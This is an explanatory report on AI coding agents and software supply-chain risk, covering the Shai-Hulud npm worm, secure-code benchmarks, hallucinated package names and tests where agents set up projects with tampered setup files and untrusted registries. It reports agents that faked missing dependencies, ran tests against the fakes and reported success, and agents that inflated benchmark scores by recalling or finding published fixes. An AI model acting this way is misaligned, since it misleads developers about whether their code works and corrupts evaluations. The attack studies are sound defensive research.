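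Shai-Hulud automated this process on npm in September 2025. It is a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself without further help from its author. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has followed its versions since then. The details vary, but a typical cycle is:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and its install script starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the machine for npm and GitHub tokens, cloud keys and other credentials, and sends them to the attacker.
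3. If it finds a working npm token, it adds itself and an install script to the packages that the developer is allowed to publish.
4. It raises each package's version number and publishes the result as an ordinary update.
5. Other developers' projects accept the update, and the cycle starts again on their machines.

By ReversingLabs' count, the first two waves compromised more than 1,000 packages and exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories. Later versions spread faster. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for web applications, within six minutes. These versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of a package's source and build process. By the end of the day, the worm had reached 169 npm packages. Eight days later, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of 323 packages in about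 an hour. They chose version numbers above the latest genuine release, so that any project whose manifest accepted newer versions would download them at the next install.

The August attack on keyv used another variant, called ChainDrop. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported over 1,300 compromised package versions in its advisory *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, and Integrity360 counted 2,251 versions of 452 packages. ChainDrop relied on an install script. npm 12 had stopped running install scripts by default a month earlier, so presumably many developers were still using older versions.

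A worm can compromise many packages at once, so one package's chance of compromise is not independent of the others'. Suppose attackers compromise 300 packages in a year, each for one day, and the tennis club's booking page depends on ten of them. The developer does one fresh install on a random day. If the 300 compromises fall on different days, the chance of installing a malicious release is 10 in 365, or 2.7%. If a worm compromises all 300 on the same day, the chance is 1 in 365, or 0.27%. Assuming independence would overstate the risk to this project tenfold. It would also miss the possibility that thousands of projects install malicious code on the same day.

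Attacks are not independent over time either. Attackers can use stolen credentials weeks later, and they can reuse the source code of one Shai-Hulud variant, which someone published on 12 May 2026. An attack on 32 Red Hat packages on 1 June used malware derived from that code. Some apparent patterns may still be coincidence. StepSecurity describes an attack earlier in 2026 on another Microsoft package, durabletask, in which attackers uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes, but Read has not linked that attack to the one on Agent Framework.

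Counting attacks is therefore better than counting packages. At least one publicly documented compromise of genuine packages occurred in every month from March to August 2026. The targets included LiteLLM in March, four packages for SAP's business software in April, TanStack in May and Red Hat in June. In July, Microsoft (2026) identified malicious versions of four packages for AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. Attackers compromised keyv in August and Agent Framework in November. On this evidence, a forecast should assume that such attacks happen at least monthly and vary greatly in how far they spread.

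### How many strangers one install trusts

Few of the people who received keyv had chosen it, because it sits near the bottom of many dependency trees and usually arrives with another package. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that installing an average npm package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. An attacker needs only one of those maintainers' accounts, and the developer who installs the package probably couldn't name most of the maintainers.

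The data are from 2018, so the averages may have changed. The study also found that attackers could use a very small number of maintainer accounts to put malicious code into most npm packages. That finding fits well with the 2026 attacks on single accounts that had hundreds of packages, or one package that hundreds of others depend on.

Developers mostly judge packages by reputation. Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2023), in *What Are the Characteristics of Highly-Selected Packages?*, surveyed 118 JavaScript developers about what makes others choose a package. The developers named good documentation, many GitHub stars, many downloads and an absence of vulnerabilities. Checking for these is a sensible way to avoid typosquats, which usually have few downloads and no history, but it offers no protection against a compromised package, because an attacker who takes over the maintainer's account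 inherits the package's reputation.

Hardly anyone reads the code of a new release before installing it. If LiteLLM's downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 62,000 happened before PyPI received the first of 13 reports. Many of these installs were probably automatic. An agent that installs packages without reading them is no worse in this respect than most existing users, but it could still add to the risk by installing new versions more often or by choosing unfamiliar packages that a person would avoid.

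## How often models write vulnerable code: controlled tests

Agents also write code themselves, and researchers test that code directly by giving a model a programming task, checking that the result works, and then attacking it. In the hardest tests of 2026, most agents produced working code for about nine tasks in ten, but most of that working code contained the flaw the researchers were looking for. Models do much better on short exercises. The results depend so heavily on the choice of tasks that no single figure describes how often models write vulnerable code.

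### How a test works

In *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Vero, Mündler and colleagues, models write the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. One of the applications is a calculator, which the researchers test like this:

1. The model gets a description of the calculator and writes the program.
2. The researchers run the program and send it ordinary requests. For `3 + 4 - 2`, it should return 5.
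3. They send it malicious requests. One contains a Python command where the sum should be, to see whether the program runs it. Another asks for `10**10**10`, a number with ten billion digits, which can tie up the server if the program tries to calculate it.

A quick way to write the calculator is to use Python's built-in `eval` function, which evaluates any Python expression. This calculator returns the right answer in step 2 but fails step 3, because `eval` also runs the attacker's command.

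Step 2 is necessary because a program that does nothing would survive every attack. A successful attack in step 3 proves that the flaw exists, but code that survives may still be insecure, since researchers can only try the attacks they have thought of.

Many studies instead use static analysis, in which a tool searches the code for known dangerous patterns without running it. This is quicker but can miss many vulnerabilities. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which the analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. Using a language model alongside static analysis can also produce a high rate. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL and GPT-4o together flagged at least 73% of the Python snippets from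 seven older models and tools as vulnerable, though no attack confirmed these findings.

Experts who review code find more vulnerabilities than pattern-matching tools do, but their count depends on the rules they apply. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) gave GPT-3.5 100 questions about encryption and tried several ways to get secure answers. After these attempts, 32 answers still broke the researchers' rules, 30 of them because they used CBC, a common encryption mode that needs extra protection against tampering. A reviewer who accepted CBC would probably have counted only two insecure answers.

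*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early study, reported that about 40% of the programs Copilot generated were vulnerable. All the tasks were relevant to security, so even then the figure did not apply to Copilot's code in general, and the models behind such tools have since changed completely.

### An import feature that passes every functional test

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe an attempt by Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, to rewrite a missing part of a Java application. The missing code imports data from an archive that a user uploads. The specification requires the program to read each file in the archive as YAML, a text format for structured data. If the tennis club had such a feature, a file might look like this:

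```yaml
member: Anna
court: 3
```

Kimi K3 read eleven files of the existing project and wrote 207 lines of code. It compiled the project and wrote its own tests, which led it to find and fix a mistake in the handling of corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests and failed all four security tests. The reason is one short call, shown here in simplified form next to the safe version:

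```java
new Yaml().load(text);                       // Kimi K3
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text);  // safe version
```

A YAML file can contain tags that start with two exclamation marks and name a Java class. By default, the library that Kimi K3 used creates an object of whatever class the tag names. Creating objects of some classes can cause the application to download code from another server and run it, so anyone who can upload an archive may be able to take over the application. This weakness is called deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used the safe version, which creates only simple values such as text and numbers.

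Ordinary archives don't contain such tags, so a developer who tried the feature would see it work. Kimi K3's own 33 checks didn't reveal the flaw either.

### Results for the models of 2026

The YAML task is one of 450 in LSCBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They made three tasks from each of 150 vulnerabilities in real software. The agent has to write a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project, and the instructions never mention security. To check the tests, the researchers confirmed that the corrected original code passed and that the vulnerable code failed even with the lines of the fix pasted in as comments. Some earlier tests searched the program's text and could be fooled by such comments.

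The researchers tested six agents in October 2026. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and resisted the attacks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also tested. It finished in the middle, so it had no obvious advantage.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark with a similar design. Its 186 tasks come from Python projects in which developers had written a vulnerable feature and later fixed it. The paper's results cover models from 2025. The best source for newer models is Endor Labs, which sells security tools and runs its own version of the tasks. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), Compagna reports that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks and code that was both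 working and secure for 37.4%.

Santos de Moura and colleagues used a third benchmark, CWEval, in which the model completes a single function. They tested 32 models on 119 tasks, with 100 attempts at each. The table compares results from all three benchmarks. The last column is the share of working solutions that failed a security test.

| Benchmark | Model and release date | Security reminder | Works | Works and is secure | Working code that is vulnerable |
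|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet, May 2025 | yes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | yes | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| SusVibes, vendor's version | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | yes | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | no | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | yes | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | no | 94% | 66% | 30% |

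### Why the rates differ so much

On CWEval, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that worked was 13 percentage points higher than the share that were also secure. The gap was 64 points on LSCBench without a security reminder. CWEval's functions are short, and each description involves one sensitive operation. For LSCBench, Wu and colleagues ranked public vulnerabilities by difficulty and favoured those whose fixes changed many files and lines.

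SusVibes and LSCBench also consist of tasks that recreate code that was vulnerable in a real project, so the original code would score 0% for security by design. An agent that scores 25% has avoided a quarter of those mistakes. But neither benchmark can show whether agents or people write more secure code overall, because both leave out the features that people wrote securely the first time, and an agent might get some of those wrong.

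How often agents write secure code also depends on the type of weakness. In LSCBench, the six agents wrote secure, working code in 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors, which programmers usually prevent with a check right next to the risky operation. They did so in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the program could reveal information it should withhold. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents don't think about how people will use and attack the finished program. That is plausible, but the task descriptions also leave out which information is confidential, so a human programmer working from them might often fail too.

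A library can prevent a mistake by requiring a safe setting. Some CWEval tasks involve checking a signed login token. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs accepted tokens they should have rejected, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library won't decode a token unless the programmer specifies which signature algorithm to accept, so nearly all the models specified one.

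Agents also copy weaknesses from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project. The versions differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They used 20 pairs from C and C++ projects and tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower in the insecure version.

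The effect was much smaller when the agent wrote a separate web application alongside existing ones. Insecure existing applications reduced the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4% on average, compared with having no existing applications. An agent that fills a gap in old code has more reason to imitate the code around it. This may also explain why the code in LSCBench was no less secure when agents had to write more of the project themselves, although more of their solutions failed to work.

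These findings make the slow repair of copied code a bigger problem, because a flaw that stays in a project for years can now also serve as an example for new code, even if no attacker planted it.

### Has security improved as fast as function?

Whether newer models seem safer depends partly on the measure. Santos de Moura and colleagues subtract the share of solutions that are both working and secure from the share that work. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024, wrote working code in 69% of attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 94%. The share that was also secure rose by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changed, from roughly 31 points to 28. But a developer who keeps only working code is still better off with the newer model, because about 30% of its working code was vulnerable, compared with 44% for the older one.

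OpenAI's models improved more. The gap fell from about 30 points for GPT-4o in 2024 to 10 for GPT-5 in 2025, and was 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. All seven model families narrowed the gap on at least one of the study's measures, but none closed it.

Some flaws have barely changed from older models to newer ones. In almost every model, working code that writes a user's text to a log file leaves in the line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Newer models have also introduced flaws. When a task called for searching text, older models used a plain search, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the search term as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), so an attacker can enter a pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, in most of the 16 worst categories,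 so upgrading a model can make some kinds of code less safe.

On the SusVibes tasks, security scores have recently improved faster than functional scores. In an early round of Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor had the best functional score, 84.4%, but only 7.8% of its solutions were also secure. GPT-5.4 in Codex had the best security score, 17.3%. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in Cursor led on security in April 2026 with 24.0%, and Fable 5.1 reached 37.4% in September. The highest functional score rose by less than three points over the same period, though it had little room to grow.

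Part of the rise in security scores comes from changes in scoring. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 17.3% on the earlier leaderboard and 21.8% on the later one. The harness also affects the results, mainly whether the code works. In April, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 84.9% of the tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but its security scores in the two harnesses differed by only 1.6 points.

Old vulnerabilities are harder to use as tests because their fixes are public, and a model may have seen them in training. In *Recall not reasoning* (2026), Compagna found that some agents had raised their scores by recalling the published fix or finding a copy of it in their workspace. Endor Labs now removes such solutions from its scores, which lowered the security score of Claude Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4% and that of Fable 5.1 from 41.3% to 37.4%. The lower scores are a better guide to how models handle new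 code, because it has no published fix to recall.

A model's memory of existing code can also make the code it writes less secure. Wu and colleagues studied 20 failed attempts by each of the six agents and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

### Security prompts, reasoning and review

Asking for secure code helps, and it can help a lot with recent models. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1 points. The added sentence hardly affected whether the code worked. People who never think about security won't add such a sentence, but the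 maker of a coding agent could include it in the instructions for every task.

More specific advice added less in the SusVibes study, where the standard instructions already included a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the model first had to list the likely weaknesses, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. The model listed about seven types of weakness per task and still often missed the right one. These results may not hold for newer models, which seem to respond better to a simple reminder.

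Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the failures. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 6,382 questions about secure programming and compared the models' answers with the code they wrote. Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to write more secure code, but they often failed to apply rules they had correctly answered questions about.

Evidence is mixed on whether models write more secure code when they reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI's large improvement on CWEval came between GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, and GPT-5, which does. But DeepSeek's models also clearly narrowed the gap, and the researchers ran all of those without reasoning. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Longer work by an agent doesn't seem to help much. In LSCBench, Claude Fable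 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the most secure solutions, while three other models took about twice as many steps and did worse.

Review looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code the agents had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers instead asked why the agents had written the code that way, the answer in 76.5% of cases was that it followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A separate review step could therefore catch many mistakes that the same model makes while writing. However, the test included only code known to be vulnerable, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a routine review would produce. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws the agents would fix correctly.

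A second model could help because models make different mistakes. In LSCBench, at least one of the six agents found a secure solution for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. To reach 44%, a developer would have to run all six agents and recognise a secure solution whenever one of them produced it.

### Generated code compared with forum answers

*Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) makes the most direct comparison with copying, though it tested an old model, a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. It compared Java code from Stack Overflow answers to security questions with the code ChatGPT wrote for the same questions. CodeQL found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's 108 snippets and 302 in the 108 from Stack Overflow.

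That difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared the two totals (p = 0.02), but not when they compared the number of vulnerabilities in each pair of snippets (p = 0.25). The paired comparison is more convincing because one snippet can contain many vulnerabilities, up to 24 in this study, and these are not independent. ChatGPT had slightly more snippets with at least one vulnerability, 87 compared with 83. These results suggest that the two sources were about equally risky.

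The count also includes problems that attackers can rarely exploit, such as code that never runs. CodeQL misses some flaws, and it may miss more in one source than in the other.

Firouzi and Ghafari found a more direct link between forum posts and generated code. They took 100 encryption questions from Stack Overflow posts that each contained at least one security mistake. When they pasted in the questions word for word, GPT-3.5 repeated almost every mistake. Asking for a secure solution fixed 42 of the answers, and pointing to the faulty line fixed another 26.

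People who paste their own code into a chatbot may therefore get their own mistakes back. The newer study by Sun and colleagues suggests that agents still repeat mistakes from the surrounding code in a similar way. Neither comparison with Stack Overflow includes a model newer than GPT-3.5, so they can't show whether today's agents write safer code than the forum provides. For short, self-contained functions they probably do, since the CWEval results show newer models in every family writing more secure code than older ones.

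## How agents choose and install packages: controlled tests

An agent can go wrong by naming a package that doesn't exist, or by installing the wrong version or installing from the wrong place. In a 2026 test of five models, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models gave did not exist. In another test, agents set up projects that specified package versions with known vulnerabilities, and they installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs.

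### Invented package names

Suppose the tennis club's developer asks a model for code that sends members a calendar invitation for each booking. The code may use a hallucinated package, which doesn't exist. Normally `npm install` fails, and the developer or agent looks for something else. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can ask models thousands of questions, collect the hallucinated package names from the answers, and publish malware under those names. The install command then succeeds and runs the attacker's code, with no error message to reveal the mistake.

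The attack is called slopsquatting, a word that Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). He and the post's author had been discussing how a registry's logs of failed requests could show which missing packages people try to install.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first systematic measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the install commands and by asking each model which packages its code needed, then checked them against lists of every name on PyPI and npm. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of the names, and the open models invented 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

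An invented package name is most useful to an attacker if it comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. But 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models.

### The rates in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers.

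| Model | Invented names as a share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per answer partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

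The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of its package names, so the best result has not improved in two years. The main change is that DeepSeek, whose model anyone can download, is now level with the commercial models. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models for a list, while Churilov took names directly from the models' answers. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

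Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them small enough to run on a laptop, invented 24.7% of their Python package names. Giving them retrieved reference material cut this to 11.5%.

The rate also depends on the question. In Churilov's data, it was 2.3% for popular older questions from Stack Overflow and 5.4% for tasks that a model wrote from descriptions of recently popular packages. Every model had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, the opposite of the 2024 result.

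### Why earlier versions of the study overstated the rates

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. They compared the models' answers with lists of package names from 2025, so packages published later counted as invented. They also treated the name in a Python import statement as the package name, but the two can differ. For example, the correct way to import the package PyYAML is `import yaml`.

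The fourth version, from November 2026, corrects both mistakes. Churilov checked each remaining name directly with the registries, using two methods for each registry, and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as missing only if all four checks failed to find it. For packages that existed, the creation date showed whether they were already there when the model named them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names and 51 were names of packages that already existed. The rates for the other models also fell by about a fifth.

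Some errors probably remain. The list that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common cases, which could make the rates slightly too high. The study also missed packages that a model listed in a manifest but not in an install command or import statement, which could make the rates too low.

### How many invented names become real packages

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four companies.

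Some of these names are unavailable. Four are in a part of npm reserved for the organisation behind Ember, a web framework, and PyPI blocks some names too. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of the list, its security team replied that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code from real conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5, and found that none of the module names appearing in hundreds of snippets were invented. When newer models were given prompts from the same conversations, their mistakes were mostly one-offs. These findings may be compatible with the 104 shared names, which appeared an average of only 26 times each in almost 200,000 answers.

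An invented package name is harmless until somebody registers it. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had become packages. One contained known malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty reservation, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be from one to 23.

A mistake by Churilov made the list of shared names public from the end of April to early November 2026, which let the study test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names became a package, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. This is weak evidence that publishing names doesn't attract attackers, because the test could have detected only a large increase and few people may have seen the list.

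The models also recommended at least 23 package names that attackers had used for malware before the study, even though the registries had already removed the malware.

Package names invented by models can spread through copying, just as insecure snippets do. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen found the npm name `react-codeshift` in 237 GitHub repositories, although no such package had ever existed. A model had made up the name, and it had spread through skill files, which are reusable instructions for agents. People had copied and even translated these files without checking the name. Eriksen registered it in January 2026 with an empty package and soon saw downloads, some of which may have come from automatic scanners. A skill file can direct every agent that reads it to the same invented name, even agents whose own models would rarely invent it.

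### Agents that can look names up

The five models in Churilov's study could only write text. An agent can search the web, query the registry or try the installation, but the study did not test whether this prevents the mistake. The evidence on agents comes from smaller tests, mostly with older models.

In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park tested three coding tools from 2025 by hand on the ten tasks, out of 100, for which models had invented the most package names. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the models alone. Cursor, which Park had connected to live search and documentation, invented fewer than the other two, but still a few. The results show that looking names up helps, but because Park used only the hardest tasks, they don't give a typical rate.

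*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents tried to install a package that didn't exist. In baseline runs with an ordinary skill file, agents did this in 3.3% of cases in Claude Code and about 1.1% in two other harnesses, OpenCode and OpenHands. The study's default model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, so agents with current models may do it less often.

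Looking up a name shows only whether the package exists. Once an attacker has registered a name that a model invented, the lookup succeeds, so the agent would also need to check who published the package and when.

Agents don't always stop when an installation fails. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report, describes four small projects that each required a package the agents could not obtain, for instance because it was on a company's private server. The agents usually wrote a fake replacement, ran the project's tests against it and reported success. In one harness, SetupX, this happened in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with such a rule in the prompt. A simpler agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem faked nothing in 16 runs. A fake replacement contains no malware, but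 the developer may believe the program works when an essential part is missing.

### Setup instructions that point to the wrong package

When a developer asks an agent to set up an existing project, the agent gets most package names from the project's files, so it has less need to invent any. The risk is that someone has tampered with those files. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, wrote small Python projects with a problem hidden in the documentation or other files. They asked agents to set up the projects and did not mention security.

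The June 2026 tests covered nine pairings of harness and model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Codex ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini, and Cursor chose its model automatically. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything, because malicious code may run during installation. The table shows combined results for most of the attacks.

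| Problem in the project | Runs in which the agent passed | Range across the nine pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the setup guide | 268 of 270 | 29 to 30 of 30 |
| Misspelling in the manifest | 270 of 270 | 30 of 30 |
| Plausible wrong spelling, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 | 2 to 30 of 30 |
| Error message that suggests the wrong package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
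| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the web | 30 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry named only in the manifest | 25 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Known-vulnerable version | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 |

Agents were good at spotting wrong package names. Most failures with plausible spellings came from Cursor, which installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs. Within Claude Code, Opus 4.8 passed every run, but the small Haiku 4.5 passed 23 of 30, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6, which passed 19.

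The agents were much worse at judging where a package came from than at spotting a misspelled name. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because models have read many warnings about misspelled packages, while instructions to use an additional registry are routine in company projects. Misspellings are also easier to detect, because an agent can recognise one from the name alone but often can't tell whether a registry belongs to the developer's employer. Most agents didn't ask the developer, which would have settled the question.

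Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was the only pairing that passed all the tests with untrusted registries. In the test with a registry on the same machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and keys. It might have missed malicious code that was better hidden.

The test of known-vulnerable versions used ten popular Python packages. Each project's manifest specified a version with a published CVE, and every agent installed it. Opus 4.8 then warned the user in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven pairings of model and tool never warned the user.

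A late warning is still useful here, because a vulnerable version usually does no harm until the program is in use. The agents had also followed the project's own manifest, and a developer who typed the install command would have got the same version. That excuse doesn't apply when an agent, unprompted, chooses an outdated version it recalls from its training data. *YUL* (2026) describes this as a separate source of known vulnerabilities.

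In a follow-up test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had to install 20 vulnerable package versions with each of three package managers. Python's pip and Rust's Cargo print no warning about vulnerabilities, and neither model gave one when using them. npm prints a warning after installing, which Opus 4.8 passed on in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in only one. Opus 4.8 warned about none of the 20 Python versions, although it had given 28 warnings in 30 runs in the main test. The follow-up asked it to start a new project and install one specific version, so the wording of a task may greatly affect whether a model warns about vulnerabilities it can recognize.

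### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf also compared the same model on the same projects in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. The table shows how often it passed with each tool.

| Model and problem | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, untrusted registry on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, untrusted registry on the web | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
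| Sonnet 4.6, build settings that switch to an untrusted registry | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, two types of misleading package name | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, and neither harness is safer overall. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for permission before running a command, which they think gives the model a chance to stop if it has identified a possible problem. They attribute the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's instructions, which makes the model treat unfamiliar web addresses as possible threats.

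Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. The harnesses differ in many ways, and the researchers ran them with nobody present to answer a permission prompt. The result does show that a rate measured for a model in one harness may be badly wrong for the same model in another. A forecast for agents therefore needs rates for specific combinations of model and harness, and those rates may change whenever a company updates its harness.

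### Security prompts and an automatic check

Security instructions in the prompt helped only with the problem they described. Bagmar and Saraf tested three instructions on the OpenAI models in Codex, using the project whose manifest named an untrusted registry. Without any instruction, the agents passed none of 15 runs. They passed 5 with a general request to be careful and 13 with an instruction to verify package names and sources. They passed 14 with a detailed rule about the install options that select another registry, but that rule almost describes the attack.

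None of the three instructions had any effect on known-vulnerable versions. An instruction to check versions against public records improved Sonnet 4.6's result from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10, though the researchers tested it on only one package. Sonnet 4.6 apparently had information about the vulnerability but didn't use it unless prompted.

In ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted registry. When the user afterwards asked for a quick security review, the model identified the problem in all ten, but the malicious code had already run.

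Bagmar and Saraf therefore wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each `pip install` command before Claude Code runs it. It blocks the command if any of these checks fails:

1. The package name is not suspiciously close to that of a popular package.
2. The package exists on PyPI.
3. Its first release is at least 30 days old.
4. The command uses only trusted registries.
5. Any manifest that the command refers to doesn't add another registry or ask for a vulnerable version.
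6. The command doesn't switch to a different configuration file.
7. The requested version has no known vulnerability that a later version fixes.

The program blocked ten of the eleven attacks tested. It missed only the error message that suggested the wrong package, an attack every agent had recognised without help. The program also checks for known-vulnerable versions, which agents very rarely refused without a specific instruction, so it complements the agents.

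The checks worked in these tests on the attacks they were designed for, but the results don't measure how well they would stop an attacker who knew the rules and, for example, waited 30 days before using a newly registered name. The program also reads only `pip install` commands, so it misses packages installed in other ways and versions that an agent writes directly into a manifest, a gap that *YUL* tries to close.

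False alarms seem rare for popular packages. The name and source checks flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, each because its name differs by one character from that of another popular package. The researchers did not measure the false alarm rate for less popular packages, where the age rule would also block legitimate new projects.

### From staged projects to ordinary use

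Ten runs are enough to show a large difference between two harnesses, but not to measure a rate precisely. If an agent fails all ten, its true pass rate for that project could still be as high as 28%, using a 95% confidence interval. Repeating one project ten times is also weak evidence about other projects with the same type of problem. The results for misspelled names and vulnerable versions are more reliable because each test used ten different packages.

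Nearly every project in the study contained an attack or a vulnerable version, so the results show what happens when agents encounter these problems, not how often agents encounter them. Bagmar and Saraf included a few harmless projects, mainly to check for false alarms. They didn't test human developers, who might also have missed most of the untrusted registries and would probably have made more mistakes than the agents with misspelled names.

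Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub to get a rough idea of how common these problems are. For 20 widely used packages in each language, they found that roughly 155,000 Python repositories and 519,000 npm repositories request exact versions that are recent and vulnerable. At most a few thousand repositories for each language use untrusted registries, and many of those registries are probably harmless private servers. An agent that sets up ordinary projects will therefore often encounter a known-vulnerable version but rarely a malicious registry.

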